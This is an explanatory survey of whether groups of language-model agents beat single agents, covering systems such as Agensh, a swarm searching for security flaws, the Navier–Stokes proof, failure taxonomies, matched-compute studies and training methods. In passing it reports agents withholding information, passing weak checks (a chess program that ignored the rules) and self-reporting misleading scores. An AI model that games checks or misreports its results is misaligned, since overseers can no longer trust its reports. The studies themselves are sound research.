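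On a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, a single agent on the DeepSeek-v4-Flash model scored 56.2%. Two agents scored 59.0% under a planner, 56.2% in a swarm modelled on Kimi's, and 71.2% with the shared notes. But Hu and colleagues had trained the note-writing model on whether the agents succeeded, so some of the gain with shared notes may come from that training.

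### How Agensh works

The largest published test of a leaderless group is Agensh, a system from Microsoft Research. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave up to 1,024 agents the same instructions, apart from an identification number, and left them to find their own work. The instructions describe a loop of five steps:

1. The worker gathers context. It reads the goal, the state of the project and its peers' notes and messages, and looks for something that still needs doing.
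2. It claims a subtask by announcing it in the shared notes. If the claim overlaps with somebody else's, the two workers settle the matter by direct message.
3. It does the work in a private copy of the project, and publishes findings that could help others as it goes.
4. It tests the result and revises it until it meets the subtask's requirements.
5. It merges the result into the main version and posts a summary with evidence that it works. If the merge fails, it takes in the latest changes, resolves the conflict and tries again.

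The worker then returns to the first step without waiting for anybody else.

A shared workspace and a messaging service support this loop. The workspace is a Git repository that stores every version of the project and blocks a merge when two workers have changed the same text in incompatible ways. It cannot detect changes that merge without a text conflict but break the program, so the workers have to test for those. The messaging service has a common channel for announcements, which a worker sees at its next turn, and direct messages, which can reach it during a turn.

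Most shared notes are limited to 100 characters, and each has a type, such as a confirmed fact, a claim on a subtask or a failed approach. The instructions describe failed approaches as the most valuable entries because they stop other workers from repeating them. Each worker receives new notes the next time it uses a shared service. With 1,024 workers, this becomes a lot of reading. The command that displays the board shows only the latest 2,000 entries, about two per worker, and workers have to search for anything older.

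Workers took on roles that nobody had assigned. In groups of 32, several workers approved a change to a program, another found a case in which it failed, and the approvers withdrew their approval until the author had fixed it. In groups of 128, workers began to choose reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024 workers, several specialised in merging other workers' code, and an author would contact a few of them and give the job to the first who replied. Zhan and colleagues call this cooperation entirely self-organised, which is true of the roles, but engineers designed the loop, the types of notes and the rule for settling collisions. Agensh therefore still depends on human ideas about how to organise work, though on fewer than a system with fixed roles does.

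### What Agensh achieved

The test was ProgramBench, in which agents get a program that they can run but not read, and have six hours without internet access to write new code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests measure how much of the original behaviour the new code reproduces. Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest of the benchmark's 200 programs, including the video software FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

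| Agents | Tests passed, mean of five programs | Points gained per doubling | Tests passed, pandoc | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | | 33.89% | |
| 8 | 20.68% | 0.46 | | |
| 32 | 26.52% | 2.92 | | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 1.13 | 50.94% | 2.44 |
| 1,024 | | | 55.06% | 1.37 |

Each gain is the average per doubling since the previous score in that column. The mean rose by 1.35 points per doubling from 1 agent to 128, but the gains were uneven, and eight agents scored hardly higher than one. On pandoc, doublings beyond 128 agents added, on average, a little over half as much as earlier ones. Pandoc is the smallest of the five programs and accounts for more than a third of their combined gain, so its results may make the method look more effective than it is.

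The groups were also faster. On pandoc, the run with 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started under the launch schedule. The run with 32 agents first exceeded that score at the 60-minute check, and the run with eight at the 90-minute check. The single agent was still below that score after two hours.

These comparisons hold the time constant, but total computation grows with the group. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so 128 agents could put in about 700 agent-hours and 1,024 agents about 4,800, compared with six for the single agent. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents took up to seven times as much agent time and added 4.12 points. A large group may be worth the money to a customer with a six-hour deadline, since one agent cannot do 700 hours of work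 by then. But the experiment did not include 128 agents working without communication, or one agent working for several weeks, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from cooperation.

Anthropic came closer to such a comparison when it had agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. In one arrangement, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. Running on the model Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 with 27 million, about three times as many per token. But the independent agents were confined to core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm's main advantage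 was therefore its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, and the researchers could have given the independent agents the same freedom. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods together found more than either alone.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most famous result from a group of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in finite time. The agents proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and a computer proof checker confirmed the result.

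OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a mixture of arrangements. The official problem has four versions. A and B are claims that the flow stays smooth, and C and D are claims that it can break down. The researchers gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the groups worked towards opposite answers. Agents could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

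The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. Across all the groups, the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. This averages roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so unless the messages were extremely long, nearly all of the output was the agents' own reasoning and code. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would work about as many hours as one agent running for a century.

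The groups of agents organised themselves internally, but human researchers in effect acted as their orchestrator and made several of the most important decisions. They began with all the open Millennium Problems and a few easier ones, including a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations). Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They told the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

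According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof relied heavily on an earlier strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their version needed an external force that was not smooth, and the missing step was to make it smooth. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster has raised the possibility that OpenAI benefited from work the pair had done with its models. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see that work before it was public, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the models.

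OpenAI reported no run by a single agent on the same problem. The model was new, and OpenAI called it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. A single copy, given the Euler solution and several months, might also have found the proof. The run showed that a group of 10,000 agents can complete a very hard piece of connected reasoning, where one false step would ruin the whole. Many people had doubted that such work could be divided at all. The group worked quickly, but OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars.

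### How groups fail

Early multi-agent systems failed often. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that seven open-source systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Experts first read 150 records of these systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then applied the same labels to 1,642 records. The percentages given for the types add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found.

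| Category | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
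| Verification | 24% | incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

A single agent could make many of these mistakes, such as repeating steps, drifting off the task or acting against its own reasoning, although Cemri and colleagues class the last two as problems between agents. Failing to ask for clarification, restarting the conversation, ignoring others and withholding information are more clearly failures of communication, but together they make up only about 12% of the failures. Most of the systems ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, so many of the failures may simply reflect weak agents.

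Cemri and colleagues argue that groups of agents often fail because of how they are organised, and that better models alone will not fix this. They changed ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer, while keeping the same model. Giving the chief executive the final word raised the success rate by 9.4%, and checking the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. The existing checks had often tested only whether the code compiled, and one chess program passed them without following the rules of chess. Standard message formats would not have prevented such failures, since the agents could already read each other's messages but still misjudged what the others needed to know.

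*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents running on newer models and found that incorrect checks best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps were still the most common failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, as agents from different companies would. Some of the older failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise there, but new ones do, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

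Anthropic's researchers had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, using different models and different instructions about how to organise. The instructions left the organisation open, prescribed certain teams or put one agent in charge as chief executive. The results depended heavily on the model and little on the instructions. As the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes that reached the main version fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their agents edited the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents did real work on shared files and still merged a high share of their changes. Every swarm produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace no human player could follow.

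## Whether the gain comes from cooperation or from extra computation

Most of the groups described so far used far more computation than the single agents they outperformed. The largest Agensh run, for example, used up to 800 times as many agent-hours as the single agent it was compared with. But a single agent can also use extra computation, by reasoning for longer or by attempting a task many times and choosing among the results. Only a group's gain beyond what a single agent can achieve this way can be attributed to cooperation. Researchers therefore run matched-compute comparisons, in which a single agent and a group can use the same amount of computation.

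### What repeated attempts achieve without cooperation

Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds "coverage". If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k even for weak agents. An agent that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. But a user who cannot recognise the correct answer and picks one of the 50 at random will be right only 5% of the time.

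Choosing the best of several attempts can take a lot of computation in programming. In mathematics, a system can often count how many attempts gave the same number, but two correct programs may look entirely different. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to judge its own programs. Sixteen threads each wrote a program, then judged and revised it for up to 16 rounds, and the system submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts. On 456 hard competition problems, this single submission was right about as often as a perfect judge's choice from 16 ordinary attempts. It took an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. Ordinary attempts averaged roughly 70,000 to 100,000 tokens late in training, so 16 of them would have taken at most about 1.6 million. Without a perfect judge, the system therefore needed about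 five times as many tokens to get the same result. The threads never read each other's work, so none of the improvement came from cooperation.

When answers are easy to compare, choosing among them by vote takes little computation. If a question has two possible answers and each of three independent voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 65% if p is 60%. With 101 such voters it is about 98%. But if p is 40%, three voters are right only 35% of the time, and adding more makes the result worse, because voting favors the answer each voter is already more likely to give.

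These figures assume that the voters make mistakes independently. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, allow for shared mistakes with one number, ρ. With probability ρ, all the agents give the same answer, and otherwise they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)V, where p is the accuracy of a single agent and V is the accuracy of an independent vote. If p is 60%, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 88% when ρ is 0.3, or 80% when ρ is 0.5, however many agents vote.

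Coverage has a similar ceiling. Suppose an agent solves half of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half, so its average success rate is 5%. Fifty attempts will then solve just under 50% of the problems, not the 92% expected if every problem had a 5% chance per attempt, and further attempts will never solve more than half. Copies of one model are likely to be unable to solve many of the same problems.

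### What "equal computation" means

Researchers match computation in different ways. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison might hold equal: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of separate samples and the number of tool calls. No experiment can easily equalise all six, so *PACE* proposes a separate condition for each conclusion. If a group loses to a single-agent method that used no more of the chosen resources, cooperation did not help. To show that cooperation did help, the group must beat a single-agent method that used at least as much of them.

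The comparison can depend greatly on whether it matches the number of answers or the number of tokens. Suppose four agents debate a question for two rounds. They write eight answers in total, the same number as in a vote among eight samples from a single agent. But in the second round, each agent also reads the other three agents' answers. If an answer makes up three quarters of the tokens in a sample and the question makes up the rest, this reading uses as many tokens as nine more samples, so a vote with the same number of tokens would have 17 samples. If agents read only the previous round, a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r samples, where r is the answer's share of each sample. If they read the whole discussion each time, the number of tokens rises with the square of the number of rounds.

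Many studies compared groups of agents with a single answer from a single agent, a much weaker baseline than repeated sampling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 cases in which a group beat a single answer and a score for repeated sampling was also available. In 53 of those cases, the group did no better than repeated sampling. Against repeated sampling or a matched budget, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

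A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues is one of the clearest examples of the whole gain coming from the agents' separate attempts rather than their discussion. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A vote on the answers that the five agents gave before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lost some of the gain.

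Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why the same debate can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong agent has a 30% chance of becoming right, and a right agent has a 10% chance of being talked into a mistake. A group that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 points from corrections and loses 6 from new mistakes, so it rises to 66%. A group that starts at 80% gains 6 and loses 8, so it falls to 78%. Both groups move towards 75%, which is the first probability divided by the sum of the two (0.3/0.4). The model leaves out how many others disagree with an agent, which real agents probably take into account.

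### The information argument for a single agent

A more general argument for single agents comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that the agents in a group pass to each other. The agents produce M from C, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality,

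I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem means that messages based on C cannot contain more information about the answer than C does. An agent that sees C could write the same messages itself and then make the same decision as the group, so its best decision from C must be at least as good as the best decision anyone could make from M.

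The theorem is correct, but it concerns the best *possible* decision, which assumes the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook facts in the middle of long texts and are easily distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version. The theorem then no longer determines which side has more information, because a good set of messages may preserve facts that a single agent would have missed. They therefore predict that groups will catch up as the context becomes longer or noisier, which agrees with the usual engineering argument for giving agents separate context windows.

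As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the argument is also about information, not computation. The statement of a mathematical problem already determines its answer, so no information is missing. The difficulty is in working the answer out, and exchanging messages might be a good way to use computation for that. The theorem also doesn't cover a group whose members find documents that the single agent would never have opened, because the group then has a different C.

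Agents can give each other missing information only when they hold different evidence, and they must still use that information well. In *PACE*'s experiment, which split the evidence among debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing among four options. That experiment used a single open-weight model, and Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 did much better on a similar test, so the poor result probably reflects a weakness of particular models rather than of groups in general.

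### Tests on reasoning questions

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of a university there. They used Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A single agent answered in one pass with the whole budget of reasoning tokens. They compared it with five kinds of group, including debaters, role-players, and a planner with a sequence of workers. Each group divided the same budget among its members.

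The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. At 500 reasoning tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for the planner and its workers. At 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela disregard that budget because it is too small for useful reasoning.

One exception at 500 tokens shows how hard it is to match budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate and the planner both scored 66.0% on one of the two benchmarks, while the single agent scored 60.0%. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini tended to produce much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, whereas a group produced more because it made several calls. They partly corrected for this by telling the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's 500-token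 score on the same benchmark from 60.0% to 45.0%, though it generally helped the Gemini models on the other benchmark.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Göttingen, reached a more favourable conclusion about groups of agents. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The study compared voting and debate with "mixture-of-agents", in which several agents answer a question, a second layer of agents reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and so on until a final agent writes the result. This method is unrelated to the mixture-of-experts design inside a single network. The methods tested could use up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer.

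| Method | Best accuracy | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3% | one pass |
| Voting | 68.7% | 10 samples |
| Debate | 70.0% | 4 agents, 2 rounds |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% | 5 agents, 4 layers |

Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents improved up to the largest size tested. An agent that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once, so reading *other* attempts seems to have been useful. But the differences are small, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error on a score near 70% is almost three points. The comparison between methods is somewhat more precise than that because they all answered the same questions.

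Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used the same benchmark with an open-weight model and got the opposite result. Debate scored 1.5 points below voting with an equal number of tokens, and mixture-of-agents did not beat voting either. The two studies measured computation differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, which is short for reading because a processor can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. An agent can therefore read other agents' answers quickly, but a token count gives reading and writing equal weight. Debate is therefore less attractive to somebody who pays for tokens than to somebody who owns the hardware. This is probably not the whole explanation, because voting had already levelled off in the Göttingen experiment and extra samples would not have helped it much. The rest of the difference may come from the choice of model or from chance.

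### Tests on tasks with tools

A group has little work to divide on questions like these. Agents that search, run code and work through many steps offer a better test. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest matched study of such agents. Its first version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark, and the latest covers 260. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions for every arrangement. They also gave every arrangement the same maximum number of steps in total, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a group.

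The table gives the single agent's average score and the change relative to it for two kinds of group.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
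| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% gain is relative, as the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Groups that debated as equals did slightly better than the single agent on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied greatly from task to task.

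The run records show why the finance and planning results differed so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, one step at a time, and did not search widely enough. In the group, one agent took the regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could build a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on this benchmark.

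Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. Its best-known finding is that adding agents tends to make the result worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for the general tendency is good (p = 0.004), but the evidence for the exact figure is much weaker, because they calculate it by dividing the coefficient for the number of agents, which could easily be zero (p = 0.487), by another coefficient. The threshold also has exceptions in both directions. Debating agents improved on a single agent that scored 62.9% on office tasks, while the orchestrator made results worse on command-line tasks where the single agent scored only 34.4%.

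Some of this tendency may have little to do with coordination. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation of any kind raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions their model usually got wrong, but only from 94.4% to 96.6% on those it usually got right. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement by any method. As models improve, a single agent will do well on more of today's tasks, but users will also attempt harder tasks on which it still fails.

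Kim and colleagues also found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, from the records of the runs, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not of the increase in wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the statistical model included other factors.

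The independent agents were also at a serious disadvantage because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or holding a vote. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how repeated attempts would perform with a good method of selection, which is the alternative that cooperation has to outperform.

Extra computation may also explain part of the finance gain. The groups and the single agent had the same step limits, but Kim and colleagues report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens at matched performance. A single agent might have closed some of the gap by using the extra tokens, or by making several full attempts and choosing among them. It probably would not have closed all of it, because groups with similar overheads gained far less on web research and office tasks, and did much worse than a single agent on planning. Extra tokens helped when the agents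 could use them on separate sources.

Whether the agents had different information explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Tran and Kiela gave every agent the same question and a fixed amount of reasoning, so dividing the work mostly interrupted a chain of thought. Kim and colleagues' finance agents had to collect facts from many places, and each could read material that the others had not.

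### When a fixed budget favours many agents

Liu and colleagues try to predict from a few measurements whether a budget is better spent on one agent or on many. For questions with two possible answers, they measure an agent's edge, the share of its answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. An agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.10.

They assume that a single agent's edge grows as a power of its computation, with an exponent β. If β is 0.2, doubling the computation multiplies the edge by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The same computation could instead run a tree of weaker agents. The agents at the bottom answer separately, and each team of b agents has its answers combined by majority vote. Groups of these results then go to another vote, and so on to the top. The tree is useful only because one context window cannot hold every agent's messages. If it could, a central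 agent that read them all would do at least as well, by the same reasoning Tran and Kiela use.

While the edge is small, each layer of voting multiplies it by

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

Here g is the gain from a vote without shared errors, which is 1.5 for teams of three and 1.875 for teams of five. ρ is the degree of shared error, which reduces that gain. γ is the reliability of messages, which is 1 if every vote arrives correctly and 0.9 if one vote in twenty arrives reversed. If α is 1 or less, the edge shrinks at each layer until the group is no better than a coin toss. If α is greater than 1, the edge grows as the number of agents raised to the power s = log α / log b. Many agents can then beat one if s is greater than β.

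The following cases, for teams of five and a β of 0.2, show how sensitive the result is.

| Shared errors (ρ) | Message reliability (γ) | Multiplier per layer (α) | s | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.53 | 0.26 | many agents |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.12 | one agent |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.86 | below 0 | one agent, since every added layer does harm |

Even in the first case, the budget must be large enough to cover the messages. If messages are unreliable, the advantage eventually ends because the group's accuracy levels off below 100%. Beyond that point, clearer messages or more varied agents help more than additional layers. Liu and colleagues also prove that s can never exceed one half, so no voting tree of this kind will overtake a single agent in the long run if that agent's edge grows at least as fast as the square root of its computation.

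Liu and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated votes. The theory also covers only groups in which every agent attempts the same question and shares only its vote. The limit of one half might not apply to a group that divides a job, runs tests or exchanges whole programs. The theory is most useful for identifying what to measure before adding agents, namely how fast one agent improves with computation, how often agents fail together and how much information their messages lose.

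### Eight workers compared with one

Some of the best evidence that agents can do better by sharing results than by using the same computation separately comes from Meta's research system AIRA₂. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An orchestrator stores candidate programs with their scores, and whenever a worker is free, it gives that worker a good program to improve or two programs to combine. It then adds the result to the store. Each worker has its own graphics processor (GPU) for running experiments.

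The scores below are the average percentage of human competitors that the system beat when using Gemini 3.0 Pro. Most of the standard errors are between three and four points.

| System | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 workers, shared store | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 workers, shared store | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 workers, no sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
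| 8 workers, shared store, self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Eight workers use 24 GPU-hours in three hours, while one worker takes a day to use the same amount. With 24 GPU-hours each, the eight workers led the single worker by 3.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Their lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to variety. A single worker may spend days refining an approach that will never win, while several workers can develop different descendants of the same program and keep the best.

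The eight workers that did not share results improved quickly but levelled off near the score a single worker eventually reached. After 24 hours they had scored 64.0 using 192 GPU-hours, while the single worker scored 63.5 using 72. Running independent workers therefore produced results faster, but sharing results raised the quality the group could reach.

Sharing worked only because the system could identify better programs. The orchestrator scored each program on data whose answers the workers could not see. When workers chose their own tests and reported their own scores, lucky results and faulty tests misled the search. After a day, eight workers scoring themselves had done no better than one worker with reliable scores, and they did not improve over the next two days.

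Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a curve to these results and calculated that the best number of workers grows with the square root of the budget, so a budget four times as large calls for twice as many workers. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the formula gives about 6 workers for 72 GPU-hours and 18 for 576. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gives about 3 and 8. No team in the experiment had more than eight workers, so the figure of 18 is an extrapolation. Doubling the team from four to eight made no clear difference after 24 or 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues limit the rule to their own design, in which workers rarely wait for each other. The comparison matched GPU time but not the number of tokens the workers used for reasoning.

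### Speed, cost and newer models

AIRA₂'s eight independent workers took about nine hours to reach what one worker reached in three days. Such a speedup can justify the extra computation, but it is weak evidence that a group can do something a single agent never could. Agensh's rising scores under a six-hour limit are weak evidence for the same reason.

Nearly all the models in these experiments are now out of date. Wunderlich and colleagues used a model from 2024, and the strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even AIRA₂'s Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the best. The arithmetic of voting and the information argument do not depend on the model, but the measured gains and losses do. Better models could change these results in either direction, because stronger agents need less help but also write clearer messages, make fewer pointless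 assignments and are less likely to abandon a correct answer.

A more recent test suggests that the first effect still matters. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents and teams on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Both companies now offer built-in support for an orchestrator with workers. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. The lack of a significant difference at maximum effort is what one would expect if teams and longer reasoning are partly substitutes, although a single benchmark could also have missed small gains. Vals AI advises users to consider raising a single agent's reasoning effort before they pay for a team.

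## Training agents to cooperate

Nearly all the groups in those comparisons used models trained to work alone. Each copy was prompted to act as a planner, a worker or a debater, and relied on what it had learned about teamwork from human writing. The poor results of some groups may therefore reflect a lack of training in teamwork more than the limits of cooperation.

Ordinary models are often bad at teamwork. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in an online role-playing game. Teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities had to coordinate over 50 rounds or more. The best model completed 52.0% of the tasks. Agents misunderstood each other, confused their roles and lost track of shared plans.

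Engineers can compensate with detailed prompts, which Epoch AI expects training to replace. It compares them to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to prompts until developers trained models to reason at length without it. Small experiments in training agents to work together are already cheap. An example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) takes about five hours on two GPUs and costs roughly $50.

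### The credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. Suppose four agents write the investor's report and it gets a low score because one of them misread a table. If training uses only this score, it will discourage everything the four agents did, including an excellent search for documents. After a successful report, it will reinforce the behavior of even an agent that contributed nothing. The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which agents deserve the reward.

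Single agents have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one score may cover thousands of tokens. The errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because useful actions occur more often in successful ones. Groups need more attempts for this to happen. If nine agents each add the same amount of independent random variation to the score, its variance is nine times that of a single agent, and detecting that one agent's action helped takes roughly nine times as many attempts. Each group attempt also takes more computation.

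Some researchers estimate each agent's contribution by asking what the group would have scored without it. Measuring this directly would require repeating the task once per agent, which takes a lot of compute if the task runs for hours. Others train only the orchestrator and freeze the workers' weights, so only the orchestrator can receive credit.

Developers can also give every agent the same credit and rely on a large number of attempts. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) points out that this has worked in the video game StarCraft, where agents trained only on the team's reward matched methods designed for credit assignment.

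### Why agents may learn to work separately

Even many attempts may not teach agents to cooperate. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) paraphrases a September 2026 interview with Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI. According to the paraphrase, multi-agent training readily collapses into a local minimum in which the agents work independently. A local minimum is a state that no small change improves, even though a very different state might be much better.

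One plausible cause is that agents' messages are not very useful early in training, so an agent that stops to read and write them does worse than one that only works on the task. Training then reinforces working alone, which leaves fewer and fewer exchanges from which the agents could learn to cooperate.

Noam Brown, whose job is to make agents coordinate, says in an interview published by Patel (2026) that groups of agents are a way to use more test-time computation when a single agent would take too long. Brown considers them less efficient because no single agent has all the context. Imas and colleagues add that Brown credits coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs and attributes the rest to what single agents can do on long tasks.

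### Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2.5, published in February 2026, describes a similar problem, "serial collapse", in which an orchestrator that could start many workers does the whole job itself. Moonshot's solution is parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL).

The orchestrator first decides whether and how to split the task. Bhabra's *The swarm that designs itself* describes the orchestrator's two special tools. One creates a kind of worker from a name and instructions that the orchestrator writes, and the other gives a worker of that kind a task. After the workers return their results, the orchestrator can start more of them or write the final answer.

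During training, the workers' weights stay frozen. The training procedure treats their results like those of a web search, as information the orchestrator received and not as decisions to reward. It changes only how the orchestrator divides the work, words the assignments and combines the results. The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

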